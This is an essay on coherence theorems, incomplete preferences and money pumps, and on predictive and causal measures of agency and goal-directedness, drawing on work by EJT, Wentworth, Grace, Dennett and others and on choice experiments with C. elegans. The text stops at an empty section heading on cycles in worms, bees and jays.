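A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60% to heads and 70% to tails. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for one worth a dollar if it lands tails. They spend $1.30 and get back $1. They can avoid this loss by making their probabilities add up to 100%, but their preferences among pizza toppings, for example, could still form a cycle.

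The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. Roughly, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. The proof represents each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are the policy's utilities in each circumstance. A flat surface separates the points the chooser can reach from the points that would be better, and the tilt of this surface gives the probabilities. If the chooser doesn't rank all the results, a policy has no single utility in each circumstance, so the proof can't begin.

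EJT also finds that Omohundro overlooked Completeness in his derivation, and so treated the absence of cycles as enough for a full ranking. A chooser that prefers A to B and has no preference between C and either of them has no cyclic preferences, but it hasn't ranked the three options.

Some critics objected to EJT's title. One loosely defined a coherence theorem as any proof that a chooser that follows certain principles has a certain property. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also includes results that only map consistent choices or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. Both definitions cover the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. EJT is happy for others to use the term this way, but points out that the argument still needs a theorem about losses. The critics are right that the title is provocative, but they haven't supplied that theorem.

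Another critic replied that hardly anyone claims a powerful system must satisfy the axioms perfectly, since it could violate them in some trivial matter that never comes up. But EJT denies a weaker claim, namely that every chooser that can't be described as maximizing expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

### The egg and the album

His counterexample involves a preferential gap. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as they would prefer a pot of eleven dollar bills to a pot of ten. But they might still have no preference after the dollar is added. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar,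 even though the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

This test for a gap assumes that the person's preferences are transitive. Someone could regard the album as exactly as good as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, perhaps because they ignore small differences. Their preferences would then be complete but not transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. No utility function fits either incomplete or intransitive preferences, but the test alone does not show which axiom has failed.

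Gaps in preferences can also affect data on many people. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, model each option as having an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs of options are not comparable. They show how one could use choice data to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, even if the data include only group totals. They apply their method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

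The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the money pump against gaps in 1997. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A⁻. The person starts with A and can trade it for B, and then trade B for A⁻. They have no preference between A and B, or between B and A⁻, so they might make both trades. They would then have A⁻, even though they prefer A and could have kept it.

Unlike the pump with the free onion slice, this one isn't forcing, because the person could refuse either trade without acting against any preference. EJT therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. Someone who has traded the egg for the album has turned down A, so under this policy they refuse A⁻ and keep the album.

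The policy doesn't require choosers to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know what offers are coming, and they can reason backwards from those offers. Suppose they have turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because they prefer A to B. This would force them to act against a preference only if they also preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, they would prefer A to C. They would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and taken A in the first place.

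The pizza customer doesn't have this protection. In the example with the free onion slice, the policy would lead the customer to decline twice and then take the onion, despite preferring the mushroom slice also on offer. A chooser with cyclic preferences can avoid the loss only by acting against one of those preferences, while a chooser with a gap can avoid it by using its past choices to decide between options that its preferences don't rank.

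### Objections to the policy

Gustafsson has a stronger pump against incomplete preferences. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, not on those already passed up. If so, it can't be irrational to trade the album for A⁻, because the person doesn't prefer the album. But the two trades together are irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational series must include an irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first trade. He concludes that the person should keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A⁻, and he uses this requirement to build a pump that does force a loss.

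EJT replies that the prediction about AI systems needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore their past options. There is little reason to expect this, since remembering those options protects them from losses without requiring them to act against their preferences. Gustafsson's normative argument also seems weak to me, because someone who knows they won't make the second trade doesn't need to refuse the first as a precaution.

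The policy needed a correction. Suppose someone turns down $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, loses, and is then offered $45. The policy as EJT first stated it forbids taking the $45, because it is less than the $50 they turned down. EJT agreed that the policy should apply only before any uncertainty is resolved. Someone who ends up with $45 in this case has been unlucky, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with their preferences.

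Suppose instead that the person can trade the egg for the album, and only then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. If they keep the egg, they miss a free dollar. EJT uses this case against a different policy, under which choosers trade only for things they strictly prefer. But his own policy, read literally, doesn't prevent the loss either, because at the first step the person has not yet turned anything down. The obvious solution is to compare whole plans at the start and reject any plan whose result is worse than another's. That still doesn't require ranking the egg against the album.

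### Whether the policy makes preferences complete

One critic argued that a chooser following EJT's policy would come to look as if its preferences were complete. To test this, suppose the chooser trades the egg for the album, the album for the egg, and the egg for the album again, then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The policy permits all of this, because the album is never worse than anything the chooser has turned down. But no utility function over these outcomes is consistent with the choices. The first two trades would imply that the egg and the album have the same utility, so the chooser should then have accepted the egg plus a dollar.

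However, the more options the chooser turns down, the fewer it can accept later. It has now turned down the egg plus a dollar, so it must refuse the egg alone, just as if it preferred the album. EJT concedes that after a wide enough variety of decisions the chooser must act as if its preferences were complete, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

The ranking it ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Suppose an identical chooser holds the egg and refuses the album plus a dollar. It must now refuse the album alone, as if it preferred the egg. The two choosers started with the same preferences, so neither ranking can explain their first choices. An observer who saw only their later choices could fit a utility function to each chooser, but that function would partly reflect the offers the chooser had already received.

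Critics also asked why an intelligent system would keep such gaps when it could work out which option it valued more. The question is reasonable when the stakes are high, but working out every comparison takes effort, and a system that learned its values from people might learn their gaps too. Another drawback of the policy is that the chooser must remember what it has turned down.

### Committees

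The AI researcher John Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. In a 2019 essay, he argued that if nobody can exploit a chooser with such preferences, we can view it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. He changed his mind after a colleague raised an objection, which *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops with an example about two people sharing a pizza.

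| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The pair receive random offers to replace their current pizza and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni.

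John and David could do better by signing a contract in advance under which each sometimes gives up his veto, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose this moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these shifts replace a 10% chance of mushroom with a 10% chance of pepperoni, which raises each person's expected utility by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that choosers with gaps of this kind have an incentive to complete their preferences, and that any chooser that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximizing a utility function.

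EJT objected in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". The committee members ignore future offers when they trade but consider them carefully when they write the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency, and that the contract might fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely. Petersen (2023) supports EJT's side in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, presenting theorems against the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. The pizza example shows that a veto can be a wasteful way to handle a gap in preferences. A committee could change how it makes decisions without agreeing on a complete ranking of toppings.

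A chooser with incomplete preferences may still have to meet some requirements. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the first box. Whichever way the coin landed, the person has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But each box is equally likely to contain the egg or the album, and the first also contains a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the person must therefore prefer the first box. Representing the person with a set of utility functions gives the same result, because every function in the set assigns the first box a higher expected utility. Someone can accept this requirement and remain undecided between the egg and the album.

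### The toy theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a result about a system that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. The system's current state and action determine its next state, and only the final state has any value. There are no trades, and no one tries to exploit the system. The theorem is that some policies can't be optimal unless every final state is equally valuable.

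For example, suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, staying is optimal only if no room is better than the kitchen. The same is true of the hall and the bedroom, so all three must be equally good. More generally, if the robot sometimes ends in one room when it could have reached a second, and sometimes ends in the second when it could have reached the first, the two rooms must have equal value. If such reversals link all the rooms, directly or through a chain, only a function that gives every room the same value fits the robot's policy.

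This is a good answer to Shah's argument that every behaviour maximizes some utility function. If only the final room matters, some policies can't be attempts to reach a better one. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the result depends on giving no value to anything before the final room. If each step could have its own reward, Shah's construction would work again.

The theorem is less useful against EJT. The robot remembers nothing beyond its current state, whereas EJT's chooser relies on its memory of earlier offers. The theorem also covers only situations without uncertainty, so it doesn't derive expected utility. Nor does it imply that a chooser with a gap loses anything by its own preferences. If such a chooser keeps the egg or the album, whichever it already has, the theorem implies only that any value function that fits its policy must assign the two equal value.

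A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected more broadly that the theorem assumes utilities attach to outcomes of a particular kind, but doesn't show that the systems people build will care about such outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that they only meant to explain what coherence requires of a system that does care about them. But the original argument was supposed to predict how advanced systems will behave, which would require evidence about what those systems care about.

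### Pressure towards consistency

Grace expects inconsistent preferences to create pressure for change. Choosers may revise their own preferences, designers or selection may favour more consistent choosers, and consistent choosers may win in competition. Inconsistency remains possible, but Grace argues that this pressure makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

She also expects the changes to be modest. Suppose a chooser will swap one red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, and loses some balls because its exchange rate is inconsistent. It will probably settle on a rate of about twelve blue balls for each red one. It is much less likely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls, even though that would also make its choices consistent. Wasting less makes a chooser better at getting what it already wants, so Grace thinks the pressure towards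 consistency is usually also a pressure towards pursuing goals.

This seems plausible, but the strength of the pressure is unknown. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years of human evolution, people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem. She also leaves open whether a truly inconsistent chooser should always want to become consistent.

As in Grace's gym membership example, the pressure depends on the chooser's actual preferences. She also describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve.

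Something that has no preferences cannot end up worse off according to them. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace therefore limits coherence arguments to creatures whose choices might frustrate their own preferences. Suppose a look-up table selects pizza toppings in a cycle and pays a cent each time. Its owner loses money and has a reason to correct the table, but the table has no such reason. Grace allows that designers' preferences and competition for resources can put similar pressure on things that have no preferences. Natural selection could likewise favour a worm that wastes little energy, whether or not the worm prefers anything.

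We therefore can't derive agency from consistency. If we appeal to a chooser's own losses, we assume that it already has preferences. If we appeal to an owner's losses or to natural selection, we can explain consistent behaviour in something that isn't an agent. Incomplete preferences don't count against agency either. The person with the egg and the album has no utility function over them, but avoids the pump by remembering past offers, anticipating later ones and comparing the results.

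## The view that agency is a matter of successful prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for beliefs and goals that starts from prediction rather than consistency. We can try to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. On his view, a thing has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. The alternatives include the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, and the design stance, which relies on what its makers built it to do. Like functionalism, Dennett's view allows very different mechanisms to have goals, but it doesn't require an internal state with a particular causal role.

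*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas treating the stone as wanting to reach the ground would leave that path unexplained. Describing a goal works better for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of its move-choosing network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and leads us to expect strong moves.

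Orseau and colleagues report Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance can apply. They explain that it only just qualifies because we gain almost nothing by attributing a goal to it. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions, and in ordinary use they lead to the same predictions.

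### Ten moves towards food

Suppose a creature starts in the middle of a corridor with food at one end. In ten trials, five with the food at each end, it moves towards the food every time. This result has a different probability under each of three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Chance of moving towards food in one trial | Chance of doing so in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| It moves at random | 0.50 | 1/1024, or about 0.001 |
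| It seeks food, with 5% errors | 0.95 | About 0.60 |
| It climbs the smell gradient, with 5% errors | 0.95 | About 0.60 |

Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of these probabilities. The ratio is about 613 to 1 in favour of food-seeking over random movement. If those were the only possibilities and we began with even odds, we should now be 99.8% confident that the creature seeks food. But a fixed rule, "climb the smell gradient", predicts the ten moves just as well, so we can't use the trials to decide between food-seeking and this rule.

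One way to break the tie is to favor the simpler hypothesis. A common convention halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. The gradient rule doesn't include food or the layout of the corridor, so it is probably shorter. If it is ten digits shorter, its starting probability is 1,024 times as high.

New situations provide better evidence. One example is a mesh barrier in front of the food, with a way round that begins by leading away from it. A food-seeker that knows the way round should take it 95% of the time, and a gradient-climber only 5%. Each detour taken then multiplies the odds in favour of food-seeking by 19, and five detours multiply them by almost 2.5 million. Moving the smell away from the food wouldn't help much, because a food-seeker that relied on smell would also go the wrong way.

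An observer could repair the mechanical explanation by adding "unless there is a barrier, in which case follow it to the end". The longer rule predicts the detours too, but each new kind of obstacle may need another clause, while "it seeks food" stays the same length.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a general calculation. They define a device as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next output. An agent also produces outputs, but the observer describes it by the utility function it optimizes. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that a system is an agent, given a record h of its behaviour, is:

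P(agent | h) = G(h) / (G(h) + D(h))

G(h) is the average probability that the agents on the observer's list would behave as recorded, weighted by how plausible each agent was beforehand. D(h) is the same average for devices.

To find G(h), the observer lists possible goals and works out the best move for each goal in each situation. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so the calculation averages over every rate from 0 to 1. To find D(h), the observer lists the situations that a device can distinguish and averages over every possible set of responses to each.

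If the creature in the corridor is an agent, its ten correct moves have a probability of 1/11, averaged over error rates. If it is a device that responds separately to "smell on the left" and "smell on the right", each run of five identical responses has a probability of 1/6, so both together have a probability of 1/36. The probability that the creature is an agent is then 36/47, or about 77%. The agent hypothesis is more probable because one goal covers both sides, while the device needs two separate responses.

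Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

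| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Straight ahead, turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by a small margin |

For the straight path to a balloon, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. The inefficient path also counts as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would probably not have got there. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the path along the walls without assuming that the object has a goal, such as avoiding them. These results match most people's intuitions, though the experimenters chose the paths as clear illustrations.

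### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but it scores how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a probability that the system is an agent. In its main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer first chooses a decision, here the mouse's move, and a target, here whether it gets the cheese. The next step is to propose a utility function over the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. A real mouse with this utility function might make mistakes, so the observer considers every level of success it could achieve. For each level, the observer takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single choice like this one, these behaviours have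 the form:

P(towards cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at a high β it almost always goes the right way. The score, which MacDermott and colleagues call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β best predicts the actual mouse:

MEG = (average log probability of its moves at the best β) − (average log probability under random guessing)

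The best β here is ln 2, which gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels the doubling. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such cases a minus sign. The creature in the corridor scores 6.9 over its ten moves, the natural logarithm of 1,024. The score therefore measures how strong the creature's behaviour is as evidence against random movement.

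If the observer doesn't know which utility function to propose, a program can search for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with the actual reward function and with this search, on a simulated walker that had to reach a corner of a grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8. An easier goal leaves more ways to succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the walker is pursuing it. The search still gave scores between 32 and 36. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward function predicted its route better.

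### Utility functions that predict nothing

Shah's construction gives every policy a utility function by building the policy's own actions into the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the target is the system's own actions. They avoid this result by letting the observer choose a target that excludes those actions. For example, a robot that always twitches left gets the maximum score when the target is its twitches. If twitching either way uses the same power, the robot scores 0 when the target is its battery charge, because its choices don't affect the charge.

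Orseau and colleagues' general method penalizes long descriptions instead, so a utility function that only lists what a robot did scores worse than a mechanical description. On the predictive view, therefore, Shah's mathematics is correct, but such a utility function is not evidence of a goal.

On this view, agency is a matter of degree, and no particular score marks where it begins. The scores don't rank systems by how agent-like they are, because they grow with the number of decisions. A thermostat that makes 1,000 correct decisions to switch the heating on or off would score 693, a thousand times as much as a mouse that always goes to the cheese but makes only one choice. Dividing by the number of decisions gives them the same score, but that is hardly a better comparison. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and warn that it can be misleadingly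 low if the observer measures the wrong target.

### Whether the system would adapt

An earlier proposal, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

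In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can try to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the probability is 30%. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and it passes the test only if it switches to left.

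The test can also distinguish what a system values from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Dennett about the thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reward. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, the program usually won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in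 a different environment.

This test seems to distinguish a goal from a lucky fit better than a score based on ordinary behaviour does. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the causal test requires the observer to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is, but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Two models of the same mouse can have the same causal structure and differ only in these labels, and the test then finds an agent in one but not the other. The score MacDermott and colleagues propose avoids the labels but may not hold in new conditions. They suggest that measuring the score after deliberate changes to the environment might fix this.

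### Dependence on the observer

All of these methods depend on the observer's choices. In one of Orseau and colleagues' simulations, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The negative log probability was 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent with a single goal, so the device was the better explanation. When the observer allowed agents to change goals, the figure for an agent fell to 30.3, which made the agent the better explanation.

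The corridor example has the same problem. The 77% figure assumes that a device responds separately to smells on the left and on the right. Suppose we instead describe a device's two possible responses as moving towards the smell and moving away from it. The ten moves then have a probability of 1/11 if the creature is a device, the same as if it is an agent, and the chance that it is an agent falls to 50%.

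Preferring short descriptions doesn't remove the dependence on the observer. A mechanical description can include a small program that calculates what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra digits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions that take long to compute. They found that this could favor agent descriptions so strongly that everything might look like an agent, and proposed an extra penalty on goals to compensate. That is a reasonable repair, but the observer decides how large the penalty is.

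Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and point out that we can always divide a goal more finely. They also imagine a maze with no cheese. MEG gives every mouse in it a score of 0, so a mouse looking for cheese scores the same as one that isn't.

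If the score measures evidence, the empty maze is not a serious difficulty, because a maze without cheese provides none. Putting cheese in the maze would provide some, and swapping the cheese for another food would show whether the mouse wanted cheese in particular. Such experiments can exclude many finer descriptions, though not all. Two observers who agree on the hypotheses, the starting odds and the record must also reach the same result about how well a model fits a system, so fit is not a matter of taste. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on those choices, so a claim that something is an agent should state them.

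Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. But networks that sort points into two groups don't pursue anything over time, so this is weak evidence about mice or more complex programs. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mice that track progress through a task, and interpret it to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing the goal itself.

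They also describe later work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what a system can do and then ask how fully it uses those abilities for a task. This avoids mistaking inability for unwillingness. Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty that this doesn't solve: the calculations quickly become impractical when several systems respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do.

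### A giant look-up table

On the predictive view, a machine could have a goal without doing any reasoning. Suppose a machine plays Go using a table that stores a good move for every possible history of the game. "It wants to win" would predict the machine's play very well, and would be far shorter than a list of the table's entries. Many people find it absurd to say that this machine has a goal, because it only looks up an entry and outputs it.

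Kenton and colleagues' test appears to give the more intuitive answer. If we changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the table would still list moves that were good under the old rules, so it fails the test. The rock and the thermostat fail in the same way. The people or programs that filled in the table would have chosen other entries under the new rules, so the goal-directedness belongs to the table together with the process that made it.

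But a bigger table could also pass the causal test. Its entries could cover histories in which the player keeps losing with moves that used to win, and specify different moves. The player would then appear to learn. A table can pass any test based on inputs and outputs in this way, even one that includes experimental changes, as long as it has entries for those changes.

Someone who holds Dennett's view can accept that such a table would be an agent, but someone who thinks agency requires the right kind of internal process must examine how a system works before deciding. The two sides can still agree about real systems. The table would be far too large to build, so when an animal or program succeeds in a wide range of new situations, we can be confident that it isn't using such a table. The objection is about what agency is, and does little to weaken successful prediction as evidence of agency.

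### Recovering beliefs and desires from behaviour

Predicting that a mouse will go to the cheese is much easier than working out everything a person believes and wants. The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson considered the harder task, known as radical interpretation. An ideal interpreter starts out knowing every physical fact about a person, including how she is disposed to behave, but nothing about her beliefs, her desires or what her words mean. Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would help the interpreter work these out. If the person's preferences satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory, Bolker's theorem yields probabilities and utilities that represent those preferences, and the interpreter could take these to be her beliefs and desires.

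Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that radical interpretation can't work with any existing representation theorem. Each theorem has at least one of three faults: it leaves several conflicting interpretations open, it demands more of preferences than real people or even ideally rational ones could satisfy, or it requires facts about preferences that nobody could learn from physical information alone.

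Jeffrey's theory has the first fault. In his theory, the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true. Preferences then depend on probabilities and utilities multiplied together, and don't always allow us to separate the two. Suppose Karla, the person in Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's discussion, is thinking about tomorrow's weather. Both of these interpretations fit her preferences:

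| Weather | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 30% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 |
| Cloud | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Rain | 30% | −0.5 | 15% | −1 |

The product of probability and utility in each row is the same under both interpretations (0.15 for sun). Both rank sun above cloud and cloud above rain, and they agree about combinations such as "sun or cloud". But Karla thinks cloud is more likely than sun under the first interpretation and less likely under the second. We could offer her a prize for a correct forecast, but to interpret her choice we would have to assume that the prize is worth as much to her in the sun as in the rain. The ambiguity would disappear if her utilities had no limit, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like that.

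Their argument assumes that there is a fact about which outcome Karla thinks more likely, and they explicitly set aside views like Dennett's, on which we project beliefs and desires onto a physical system. A defender of the predictive view could reply that if two interpretations predict the same behaviour in every situation, neither is more correct. This reply is consistent, but hard to accept about a person, because Karla can presumably tell whether she expects sun or cloud, even if her preferences don't show it. The reply is more convincing for the creature in the corridor, since we have no independent reason to believe that there is such a fact about it.

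The argument is also compatible with learning a good deal from behaviour if we make further assumptions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a simulated doctor whose patients have two diseases that nobody can observe directly. An observer could work out how likely the diseases were, and which caused the other, by changing the diseases (for example, curing one) and recording how the doctor's treatments changed. The method identified the causal structure accurately even when the doctor sometimes chose the worse treatment. But it applies to a doctor who already does fairly well at a task, so the observer has to assume a goal before using the behaviour to work out what the doctor takes into account.

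## Whether simple organisms choose consistently

Biologists can test an organism's choices for consistency without assuming that it has a mind. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with none, but both move towards some foods rather than others. The worm has passed a version of the GARP test, so it would be a candidate for agency if consistent choice were a sign of it. Some honey bees, which have far more neurons than the worm, have failed a simpler test.

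### A budget for a worm

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered worms two kinds of bacteria, *Comamonas* and *Bacillus simplex*. Worms grow faster on *Comamonas*. A suction clamp held each worm by the middle at the boundary between two streams of liquid, each carrying one of the foods. The worm's head swung freely from side to side, so it could feed from either stream. Worms swallow by contracting the throat, and electrodes recorded each contraction, or pump.

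Pumps took the place of money, so the price of a food was the number of pumps a worm needed to swallow a given amount of it. Doubling the density of the bacteria halved the price. The budget was the worm's total number of pumps. Some worms pumped much more than others, so Katzen and colleagues used the share of its pumps that each worm made in each stream. A worm that made 60% of its pumps in a stream of density 2 counted as eating 1.2 units of that food. The budget needed no enforcement because a worm could not use the same pump in both streams.

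The experiment used 203 worms and seven combinations of densities. About half the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods, while the rest had encountered neither. Each worm faced only one combination, for twelve minutes, because a longer session might have filled it up and changed its choices. Neither group's average choices violated GARP.

This test was easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass 87% of the time on the seven budgets, but only 6% of the time on a set of eleven budgets that researchers often use with people. The worms never faced those eleven budgets, so Katzen and colleagues predicted their choices from the first seven and estimated that worms would pass with a probability of at least 98%.

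The use of averages weakens the result further. Each worm faced only one budget, so no worm could choose inconsistently. If every worm had divided its pumps at random, the averages would have been close to an even split on each budget, and a chooser that always splits its budget evenly never violates GARP. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out random choice by individual worms.

Other results do rule it out. Worms spent a larger share of their pumps on the better food as it became denser relative to the poorer food, and worms that already knew both foods favoured the better one more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, both groups spent most of their pumps on the poorer one.

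### Consistency from a steering rule

A simple response to food density is enough to make a worm's choices consistent. Suppose the better food has density 1 and the poorer food density 2, and the densities are then swapped. A worm contradicts itself only if it makes more than two-thirds of its pumps in the thinner stream both times, which can't happen if it shifts towards whichever food has become relatively denser. Katzen and colleagues prove more generally that a worm's choices satisfy GARP on any set of budgets if the share of pumps it makes on a food never falls as that food becomes relatively denser.

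The worms followed such a rule by steering. They pumped at about the same rate in both streams but bent their heads further towards the preferred side, so they spent more time there. A worm could do this by responding to the difference between the two sides as its head moves, without comparing one mixture of foods with another.

To find the neurons responsible, Katzen and colleagues tested worms with a mutation that impairs two pairs of sensory neurons, AWC and ASE. Experience with the foods had no detectable effect in these mutants, but they still preferred the better food, so other neurons must contribute to that preference. AWC responded within seconds to a switch from the better food to the poorer one, and more strongly in experienced worms.

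AWC might therefore seem a good candidate for a neuron that registers utility. To check, Katzen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the worms' choices, of a kind that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (βh^ρ + (1 − β)m^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here h and m are the amounts of the better and poorer food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ measures how easily one food substitutes for the other. The function fitted the average choices well, and β was higher for the experienced worms. But AWC's activity across the seven combinations did not track this utility, the share of pumps that went to the better food, or any of the measures of food value that Katzen and colleagues tried. They suggest that AWC signals changes in food quality. The worm has twelve pairs of food-sensing neurons, so a signal of value could still exist elsewhere or be spread across several pairs.

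### Cycles in worms, bees and jays

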